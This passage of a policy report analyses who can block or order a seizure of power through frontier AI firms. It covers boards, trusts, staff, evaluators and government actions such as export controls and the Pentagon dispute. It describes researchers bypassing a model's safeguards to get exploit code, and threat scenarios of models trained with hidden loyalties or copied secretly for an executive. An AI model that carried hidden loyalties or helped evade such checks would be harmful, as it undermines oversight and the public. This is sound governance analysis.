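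The committee can do almost nothing except block. Someone who captured it could delay a product or stop the committee from objecting to a dangerous one, but could not use it to take over a model or appoint a chief executive. That makes it a useful pattern for a government veto. Its independence is weaker, because the foundation's board chooses its members and most of that board also ran the company when the new structure began.

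A power to block releases also fails to cover models used only inside the firm. A chief executive who wants a model that obeys one person doesn't need to release it. The model can write code and help train its successor without the committee ever having a release to block. A check on seizure of power has to cover training and internal use as well, or at least ensure that someone learns when they become dangerous.

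Fortune reports that Fried, a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, thinks the change does not solve the firm's underlying problem. The firm's history supports some of that doubt, because in 2023 its board had more formal power over the chief executive than almost any other board in the industry, but failed to keep him out after firing him.

### Founders who can outvote everyone

Mark Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder, with around 60% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta's directors can question him or resign in protest, but if they tried to dismiss him, he could replace them. However many members the board has, Zuckerberg may be the only real veto player on any decision he cares about enough.

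SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is much the same. Musk runs the firm and controls most of the votes. An outsider trying to seize power through the firm would have to win over or frighten only Musk, and the board would be a weak obstacle if Musk tried to seize power himself.

At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half the votes, but neither has a majority alone and neither is chief executive. An executive at DeepMind who tried to take control of its models would have to get past Alphabet's management, its board and, in the end, the two founders. A founder who tried to do the same would need the support of the other founder or of enough other shareholders.

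Under the break-even rule, a government veto would add more protection at Meta or SpaceX than at a firm with several independent checks, provided the official holding it did not depend on the firm's founder. Anthropic falls between these cases because its founders can win any ordinary shareholder vote but cannot choose most of the board.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Four of its six members made the decision, and they said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The nonprofit controlled the company, so neither investors nor staff had a vote on the matter, and the directors chose their own successors. By the usual formal tests, this board could stop its chief executive.

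Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the directors to reverse the dismissal. Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, offered Altman a job and made clear that his colleagues could join him. On Monday, employees threatened in a public letter to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman.

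Late on Tuesday, less than five days after the board fired Altman, OpenAI announced that he would return. Three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

So the staff and investors reversed a lawful board decision without having a vote on it. The staff could do this because OpenAI was worth little without them and Microsoft had offered to hire them, which made their threat to leave more believable. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

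This case matters for judging private checks because the employees, whom people often expect to restrain their chief executive, helped him prevail over the board. Their support for Altman doesn't settle whether the directors were right. Former board members later testified, in a lawsuit that Musk brought and lost, that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune. The staff may have known less than the directors did, and the board never gave them a full explanation.

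This changes the risk for the open route, where the chief executive had to capture the board (probability 0.2), the trust (0.3) and the staff (0.5), for a total risk of 3%. Suppose that whenever the staff side with the chief executive, they also force the board to give in. The board then adds no protection, and the risk rises to 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. The staff's power over the board makes the seizure five times as likely, even if nobody bribes or threatens a director.

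In a similar revolt at Anthropic, employees could vote their shares. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Support on the scale of OpenAI's in 2023 would meet a two-thirds or even a three-quarters requirement. Overruling the trust may be fair to a chief executive whom the board dismissed by mistake, but it would also help one dismissed for actual wrongdoing.

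### What staff can still do

Staff can block more than board decisions. They can also refuse to train a model or to remove a safeguard. But now that AI writes most of the major companies' code, threatening to leave gives staff less leverage than it did in 2023. The few who control access to the models or check the AI's work may keep their leverage longer than other staff.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter had more signatories than the one at OpenAI, but they came from several firms that together employ many thousands of people, and they did not threaten to resign. The letter blocked nothing by itself. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not slow down in this way on its own and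 wants the whole industry to act together.

The letter is still evidence about motive, because over a thousand people inside the industry signed a request for outside limits on their own work. Some of them might refuse a plainly illegitimate order from a chief executive, but they could not object to a secret order they did not know about.

Whistleblower laws are meant to help with that. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the firm with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who used it informed about the investigation.

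The law has limits that matter for a seizure of power. Its special protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who notices a strange copy of the model. Its definition of catastrophic risk centres on mass casualties and very large property damage, so it might not include a chief executive's demand for private, unmonitored access. That demand might not break any other law either.

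More general laws fill part of the gap. California protects workers in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. New York's labour law also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Someone who reports a lawful but alarming concentration of power could still lack clear protection.

Even a well-protected whistleblower can't stop anything directly, because someone else has to act on the report. Reporting to a board that the founder controls may achieve little. A report to an attorney general can lead to an investigation, but perhaps too late to stop someone from copying a model. Whistleblower protection is most useful when the report reaches a body that can block the act in time.

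### Evaluators who can look but not stop

Embedded evaluators have better access than most whistleblowers and fewer reasons to fear the firm. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish its findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

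Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and METR's staff do not. If they found a hidden loyalty in a model, they could warn the board and publish their findings, but the firm would still decide whether to use the model.

The White House accord of September 2026 has the same limitation. Its four layers of oversight inform or advise, but none has a veto. A firm that receives an unwelcome finding may face embarrassment, pressure from customers or new legislation, but it can still go ahead.

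Such bodies can still make a seizure much less likely by giving others a reason to act. In the secret copy example, better information alone halved the plan's chance of getting past the directors. An evaluator could achieve that whole reduction without any power to block the plan. The benefit disappears if the chief executive can keep the project outside the evaluator's scope, or if the directors who get the warning are already captured.

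The table below lists the answers to the five questions for the main bodies. The OpenAI entries describe the structure that took effect in October 2025.

| Body | What it can stop | What it can order | Who appoints and removes its members | What it gets to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Any decision of management, if it learns of it in time | The dismissal and choice of a chief executive | The trust elects four directors and can generally remove them; the general vote elects three | What management reports, and company records on request |
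| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No single decision | The election and removal of four directors, one seat needing extra approval | Trustees choose new trustees; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Before the public offering, it had a right to advance notice of certain acts |
| Anthropic's co-founders | Mergers, charter changes and other matters that need a general vote | The election of three directors | Nobody outside the group; their special share lapses if too few remain | What they learn in their jobs at the firm |
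| Anthropic's employees, as shareholders | An attempt by the founders to overrule the trust | Nothing alone | Management hires and dismisses them | What they see at work |
| OpenAI Foundation | Company decisions, through the directors it appoints | The appointment and removal of all the company's directors | Its own board | Much of what the company's board knows, through shared members |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The release of a model | Safety measures | The foundation's board | Safety reviews, and company board meetings through its chair |
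| Mark Zuckerberg at Meta | Any shareholder proposal, and most decisions as chief executive | The election of the board | The board can dismiss him as chief executive, but he can replace the board | Whatever he asks management for |
| Staff without special votes | Work that the firm cannot do without them | Nothing formally, though OpenAI's staff helped force a reversal in 2023 | Management | What they see at work |
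| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | Nothing | Their own organisations, under an agreement with the firm | Near-employee access at Anthropic, and an agreed scope at OpenAI |

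## Find out what the US government can already block or order

A law that gave a public body a veto over frontier AI firms would add to the powers US officials already have. They can block foreigners from using a model, stop buying from a firm, label it a security risk or threaten to requisition its services. Congress created most of these powers for other purposes, such as keeping military technology away from rivals and keeping sabotaged parts out of weapons. None requires an official to show that anyone is trying to seize an AI.

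The five questions about a board or a trust also apply to these officials. The answers about appointment and removal hardly vary within the federal government. The president appoints the secretaries of commerce, war and the treasury with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss any of them at will.

Besides blocking actions and giving orders, officials can apply pressure by using one power, or threatening to use it, to get something that no law lets them demand.

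### A review that firms could refuse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order invites AI developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The firm and the government can then choose the trusted partners together.

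The order gives officials information but no power to block, and it expressly rules out reading the scheme as a licensing requirement. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. The scheme would also do little to prevent a seizure of power, because a test of hacking ability doesn't check for hidden loyalties, and a chief executive who planned to misuse a model in secret would not volunteer it for review.

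The NSA also uses the models it classifies. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays a Financial Times report that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to conduct cyberattacks. An agency that wants a capability has a reason to limit others' access to it. Officials also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the newsletter. If so, the government was learning more about the models while telling the public less.

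The promise not to require licences was weak. It covered only one section of the order, the president could revoke it at any time, and the order gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power.

### How the government took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

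Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the government's response by raising concerns with the White House.

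At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

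Talks followed, and Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as one of the main officials involved. On June 26, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public got Fable 5 back on July 1.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The Center for AI Safety answers that Anthropic had thought the model too risky to release without safeguards, so easy ways around them could justify government action. That is a good reason to give officials such a power, but Anthropic's test results suggest that this flaw was minor. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though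 it says that the Commerce Department's testers also found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Amazon's part in the affair suggests that an investor can have influence over a firm that its voting rights don't show. Amazon's stake in Anthropic carries no general vote, and Amazon sells AI models of its own. Jassy may have acted in good faith, since a responsible partner should report a security flaw. But if an official can stop a product quickly and without giving reasons, a rival or an unhappy investor can try to use that official against the firm.

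### Who could have stopped the directive

Nobody inside Anthropic could have lawfully stopped the order. The board could have met by telephone within 90 minutes, but its only choice would have been whether to obey or break the law. A wilful breach of export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have replaced directors, but the new ones would have faced the same choice. The founders' votes and the staff's threats to leave can decide a dispute within the firm, but they had no bearing on an order from outside.

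Within the government, the president could have overruled Lutnick at once. Congress could have passed a law, but that would normally take months, and the president could have vetoed it. The courts were the only check that didn't depend on the president.

A judge can suspend an order within days or even hours if the case is urgent enough. But the main export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging an agency. Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the directive went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, gives some support for the first argument. It cites research that doubts whether rules written for discrete transfers of information between known parties can cover an AI that answers anyone's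 questions.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, did sue, but the government lifted the controls within a week of the first report of the suit.

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon suggests how fast a court might have acted. The company sued on March 9, and a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, according to the company's later brief (Anthropic, 2026). At the same pace, a suit filed on June 12 would have produced a ruling on June 29, one day before the government lifted the controls anyway. The directive took effect in an hour and a half, so even a fast court would have left officials more than two weeks to bargain.

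### What the government obtained

During those weeks, Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work with official testers, teams for shared government priorities, and a large amount of computing power for research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its restrictions after the company agreed to security commitments.

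Most of these promises would make the public safer, and Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years before the directive. But ten days earlier the president had described early access as voluntary, and the power to stop a product gave officials a way to bargain for that access.

HSF Kramer cites reports from late June that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model and at first limit access to approved organisations. The request seems to have been enough without an order. When officials have just taken one company's best product off the market, they can expect the next company to listen to a request.

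From June 26 to June 30, approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public could use neither model. This was a mild, brief example of the exclusive access that Forethought lists as a risk factor for coups. It probably did no harm, because the approved organisations were using the model to defend their own systems. But an official could use the same procedure to keep strong AI for political allies, by ordering a general shutdown and then approving exceptions one by one.

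The directive would have been a poor defence against a seizure of power by insiders. It stopped foreigners from using the models, but it didn't stop Anthropic from training other models or prevent American executives from using them privately. A chief executive who was a US citizen could have complied fully while keeping a secret copy. The ban on foreign employees could even help such a plan, if it excluded researchers who might have noticed something odd.

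Frazier also objects that nobody could have predicted the directive and that the government did not send similar letters to other firms whose models had advanced hacking abilities. A firm that doesn't know the rules can't protect itself by following them, so it can only try to stay on good terms with the people who enforce them.

### A firm that tried to limit the military

Before June, Anthropic had already lost business for refusing to give the government what it wanted. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The company's chief executive defended both limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He cited the dangers of state surveillance and of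 weapons without soldiers' judgement, and he thought current AI systems were not yet reliable enough to control weapons alone.

These limits matter to seizure of power because a government that wanted to stay in office illegally could use mass surveillance and weapons that carry out any order. A supplier's refusal to allow either is a private check on the state, just as a board's refusal is a private check on a chief executive.

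Anthropic's limits on military use of its model were a weak check from the start. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits existed only in contracts, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see how the military used the model, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. The company might never have known if the Pentagon had broken the terms.

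In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the military's partners. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits.

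Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry to meet military needs. The government threatened to use the Act to give the firm orders, and to use the designation to bar it from certain sales. As Amodei pointed out, the two threats were contradictory, because the designation implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the Act implied that it was essential. They make more sense as pressure, since each gave the firm a reason to sign.

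Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using its technology. Hegseth then ordered the military's contractors, suppliers and partners not to do any business with the company. Taken literally, the order threatened Anthropic's supply of computing power, because Amazon and Google provide much of it and also work for the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations.

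### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon based its formal designation on two statutes, which must be challenged in different courts, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic went to the federal trial court in San Francisco to challenge the use of a defence procurement law. It went directly to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, to challenge the use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies across the government.

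The courts disagreed early on. The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's actions in March. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation before it. The court reasoned that one company's financial losses were a lesser harm than court interference in military purchasing during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

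On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and gone beyond the procurement statute, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. No law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies.

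The government's conduct had weakened its case. It had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force. Its written justification was a four-page memo that came after Trump's and Hegseth's public announcements. The memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal designation, that the two sides were very close to a deal. In the memo, Michael also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to consider it a greater risk.

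The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law defines risk more broadly, covering any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority thought good intentions made no difference. They also thought it didn't matter that Anthropic could not turn off a deployed model, because the company shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The judges also found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

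Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as limited to subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings can stand together. Anthropic therefore defeated one designation but remains under the other. On October 13, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, based on its reversal of three major rulings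 for the executive since 2018.

### When refusal has a price

The Pentagon, like any customer, had the right to reject a seller's terms. If it had only ended its contract, worth up to $200 million, Anthropic would have lost a customer and other firms would have learned little. A designation also affects the company's contracts with other firms, so the threat of one gives a company more to lose by refusing. Lin's ruling treats that added loss as punishment. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, an official can lawfully impose it on any supplier whose refusal, together with its control over future versions, looks like a risk to military operations.

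The case for the government is that elected officials, not company executives, should decide how the military operates. If Amodei could approve or forbid particular operations, an unelected executive would hold a power over the military that could itself help someone seize power. Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted something like this, because its leaders said in one meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role beyond the limits on use. A fixed rule against two uses gives an executive much less power than the right to judge each operation, so the design of a private check matters as much as the design of a public one.

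Competition weakens refusals even without punishment, because an official who wants a system for mass surveillance needs only one willing supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many others to choose from. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 60% chance of refusing. With one supplier, the official gets the system 40% of the time. With four that decide independently, at least one agrees 87% of the time. If the threat of a designation halves each supplier's chance of refusing, these figures rise to 70% and above 99%. Punishment therefore makes the most difference when there are few suppliers or when one has a much better model than the rest.

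### Ending the supplier's veto

The administration turned its position in the Anthropic dispute into a general policy on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that their personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

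Much of this is sensible, because an army can't rely on a weapon that its maker might switch off mid-battle. The clause also protects against one kind of seizure by insiders. If a chief executive wanted to use an update to give military systems a secret loyalty, the agency would have to know about the update and approve it. This safeguard would work only if the agency could find the hidden loyalty in the update, but the memo also orders tests and addresses whether systems can resist tampering.

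The clause has the opposite effect against incumbents. If a president gave illegal orders through military AI, the supplier could not shut it off. The officials and officers running the system would have the power to stop it, but the president commands most of them. In the list of routes, the clause therefore removes the supplier as a veto player from every route that uses an AI system the military already has.

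How much else it removes depends on what counts as preventing use. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, describes the demand as a ban on "kill switches" in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz). A contractual limit is not a kill switch, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own limits. But an agency could read a ban on certain uses as an attempt to prevent use, and a firm that repeatedly insisted on such bans in its contracts could then lose all of those contracts.

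The memo forbids national security agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law. Nguyen objects that it leaves open who decides what is lawful. The supplier, the executive, the courts and Congress might all give different answers, and in practice the executive answers first. The other contributor, Michael Horowitz, a former defence official, thinks this kind of accountability works only if those enforcing it respect checks and balances. Like the order of June 2, the memo creates no right enforceable in court, so a citizen could not sue to enforce its promises about civil liberties.

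A week after the memo, the US government used the June directive to make Anthropic cut off allied governments from a model that was important to their security, Just Security observes. The memo seeks to prevent such a cutoff at home. The administration evidently understands how much power comes from being able to switch off an AI that others depend on.

### A check that the president does not appoint

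State officials used another kind of power over OpenAI. Its nonprofit is a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and in both states the attorney general can go to court to protect charitable assets. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could each have tried to stop the company from restructuring, but in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the change in return for conditions.

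The conditions keep the nonprofit in control of the company and preserve its safety committee's power to halt a release. On safety and security issues, they require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Under these conditions, the two officials can object to a change or ask a court to enforce the terms, but they can't order OpenAI to build, release or hand over anything. Their states' voters elect them, and the president can't dismiss either one. A president who had gained control of the secretaries of commerce and war would still have to deal with the two state officials separately.

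The attorneys general had so much influence because OpenAI needed their cooperation for a single, very valuable transaction, and it no longer does. To enforce the conditions now, they would have to notice a breach and perhaps spend years in court. They have no similar influence over Anthropic, which was never a charity. Congress could also restrict what states may do. The Center for AI Safety reports that a draft federal bill would override local laws on AI development, though it would not necessarily affect old laws on charities.

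State officials, like federal ones, can be tempted to demand unrelated benefits in return for approval. In one small and harmless example, Bonta announced the agreement together with a commitment by OpenAI to stay in California. That commitment has no obvious connection with keeping AI safe or charitable assets in charitable use.

Of the powers that officials used or threatened to use, only the Defense Production Act is a command in law:

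| Power | Kind | Who holds it | Who can overrule its use, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of models before release | Gives knowledge only | The NSA and other agencies | The firm, at once, by declining |
| Export controls on a model | Block, and pressure while officials bargain over lifting it | The commerce secretary | The president at once; a court in days or weeks, if somebody sues |
| Ending or refusing contracts | Pressure | The heads of agencies | The president at once; courts only in limited cases |
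| Supply-chain designation | Block on certain sales, and pressure on the firm | The secretary of war | The president at once; the courts took between 17 days and more than six months |
| Defense Production Act | Command, though its reach over limits on AI use is unsettled | The president, who can delegate it | A court, if somebody sues; Congress by statute |
| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | Block | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | A court, if the company contests enforcement |

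The president can overrule almost every federal use of these powers immediately, but the checks on the president work slowly. A new veto given to another of the president's appointees would have the same weakness.

### Can firms restrain the state?

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein is more hopeful about private resistance in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). He argues that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook restrain government surveillance because agencies need their cooperation to get people's data. The companies have commercial and ideological reasons to resist, and they can do so by insisting on formal procedure and going to court, designing products that make surveillance harder, and rallying legislators and the public.

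Rozenshtein thinks this resistance also helps the courts and Congress do their work. A company that goes to court gives judges a chance to rule on a practice they might otherwise never have heard of, and one that goes public gives Congress a reason to ask questions. In 2016, for example, the FBI got a court order for Apple to write software to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the order in public and in court until the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case.

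Anthropic tried all this in 2026, with mixed results. Going to court worked quickly in California but not in Washington, and the company did not go to court in June. It also had a lot of public support. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, retired military leaders and several trade associations filed or joined briefs on its side in the D.C. Circuit, and Rozenshtein filed one too. But Michael's memo had already cited the company's statements to the press against it, which suggests that publicity can lead to the punishment it is meant to prevent.

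Technical design proved the least useful. Apple can sell a phone that even Apple can't unlock, so no order the government gives the company would help. Anthropic's only comparable way to make a model useless for surveillance once the military has it is to train the model to refuse. But the D.C. Circuit treated the company's control over training as part of the risk, and NSPM-11 gives agencies a reason to reject any product whose maker might use that control against them.

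The government can also replace an AI model more easily than it can replace a company that holds data it wants. If the messages it wants are on Apple's or Google's servers, it can't get them from another company. But within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The surveillance that Amodei feared would rely on data the government can already buy, so the government would need a capable model from some company but no cooperation from the companies that first collected the data.

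Rozenshtein thought corporate resistance could also do harm, because a company weakens self-government when it uses technology to keep officials from exercising lawful powers. Hegseth made much the same complaint about Anthropic. The strongest part of Rozenshtein's theory is its claim about the other branches of government. Anthropic could not keep the military from finding another supplier, but its refusal led to the publication of the government's emails and internal memo, a ruling that officials had broken the law, and a dissent that the full appeals court may yet adopt. Anthropic was rich enough to lose the government's business and keep fighting. A smaller supplier, given the same three days to answer, might have signed.

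## Test whether another veto stops a seizure or protects one

A veto that would have blocked a seizure of power can also protect one that has already succeeded. We can use Tsebelis's theory to work out which it will do from the veto holders' positions and the status quo.

### Positions on a line

We can place every possible arrangement for controlling a firm's AI on a line from 0, where many people share control, to 10, where one group controls everything. We assume each actor has an ideal point, the arrangement that actor likes best, and prefers whichever of two arrangements is closer to it. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, makes the same assumption about parties and policies. Real trustees and officials care about more than one question, but a single line is enough for the main results.

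The winset of the status quo is the set of arrangements that every veto player prefers to the current one. If the winset is empty, nothing can change. Miller (2000), in *Veto Games*, finds the range each player would accept by measuring the distance from the status quo to the player's ideal point, then going the same distance past the ideal point. A player at 5 who faces a status quo of 3 will accept anything between 3 and 7. The winset is where all the players' ranges overlap.

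*The Treaty of Nice, the Convention Draft and the Constitution for Europe* (Yataganas and Tsebelis, 2005) defines the core as the set of points that no other point can defeat. When every veto player must agree, the core on a line runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest, because any move within that range takes the outcome further from at least one player's ideal point.

Suppose a firm's trust is at 2, its staff at 3 and its board at 4, with the status quo at 3. The core runs from 2 to 4 and includes the status quo, so nothing can change. The trust would like control to be slightly more widely shared and the board would like it slightly less shared, but neither will accept the other's change. A would-be seizer who wants 9 cannot get their consent.

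### A veto with nothing to do

If a government that also stands at 3 gets a veto, the core still runs from 2 to 4, so the new veto makes no difference. The government is absorbed, like the board of OpenAI's foundation, and Tsebelis proves that this happens to any player who stands among the others. A player prefers a proposal to the status quo if their ideal point is on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the two. If the trust and the board are both on that side, so is anyone who stands between them. The government therefore never blocks anything that the trust and the board would both accept.

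By this test, the trust and the board absorb the staff too, but few people would call it useless for staff to be able to refuse an order.

Suppose the seizer then captures the trust, the staff and the board, and all three move to 9. Each now accepts any arrangement above 3, so without a government veto the seizer gets 9. The government, at 3, already has the arrangement it likes best, so it refuses every change and blocks the seizure on its own. An absorbed veto therefore has no effect now but could still block a seizure later. Tsebelis can leave absorbed players out because he takes preferences as given, but an analysis of seizure has to include them because a seizer can change the other players' preferences.

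French presidents can refuse to sign ordinances, which are measures that the government issues itself instead of passing them through Parliament. Tsebelis notes that this veto makes no difference while the president and the parliamentary majority are allies. When the right won a majority under the Socialist president François Mitterrand, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A government veto over one way of transferring an AI model would be just as easy to avoid if the firm could transfer the model another way.

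The government's position also matters. A government at 6 would accept almost anything between 3 and 9, so it would allow nearly all of the seizure. Such a government need not be corrupt, since it might sincerely want tighter control of AI for security reasons. Miller finds that a veto restricts others most when the status quo is close to what the veto holder wants, and may barely restrict them when the status quo is far from it.

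How much the seizer gets also depends on who makes the proposal. The player who makes it, called the agenda setter, can choose the point it likes best among those the others will accept, because they can only accept or reject the offer. If the government prefers 5 and the captured board makes the offer, the board can propose just under 7. If the government makes the offer, it proposes 5. When an agency can only approve or reject a firm's plans, the firm is the agenda setter and has this advantage.

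### When the seizure comes first

So far, the seizer has needed the others' approval. But a chief executive might lock everyone else out of the model before anyone votes, which would move the status quo to 9. If the trust, the staff and the board still hold their old views and can still act together, they can return to the old arrangement at 3, because all three prefer it to 9.

Now suppose the firm's three bodies also need the consent of the government, which stands at 8. Perhaps some officials have got used to privileged access and think the chief executive has gone only slightly too far. The government is one step from the status quo, so it accepts nothing below 7. The three bodies can get 7 if they make the offer, while the government would offer 8. The chief executive moved control by six steps, and at least four of them remain in place.

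| Status quo | Who must agree | What can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Trust at 2, staff at 3, board at 4 | Nothing |
| 3 | The same three, and a government at 3 | Nothing |
| 3 | Trust, staff and board, all captured and at 9 | Anything above 3 |
| 3 | The same captured three, and a government at 3 | Nothing |
| 9 | Trust at 2, staff at 3, board at 4 | Anything below 9, including a return to 3 |
| 9 | The same three, and a government at 8 | Only points between 7 and 9 |

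A government at 8 would also have approved the seizure if asked, because 9 is closer to its ideal point than 3. The dividing line is 6, halfway between the two arrangements. Veto players below 6 refuse the move from 3 to 9 and accept the move back, while those above 6 do the opposite. If there are veto players on both sides of 6, neither move can pass, and whoever has the AI keeps it. A seizer who needs everyone's consent therefore needs every veto player to be above 6, while one who acts first needs only one there to block the move back.

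If a seizer has an illustrative 20% chance of capturing each of four bodies, independently of the others, the chance of capturing all four is 0.16%, while the chance of capturing at least one is 59%. So if undoing a seizure takes the consent of all four, an attempt to undo it will fail more often than it succeeds, because one captured body can block it.

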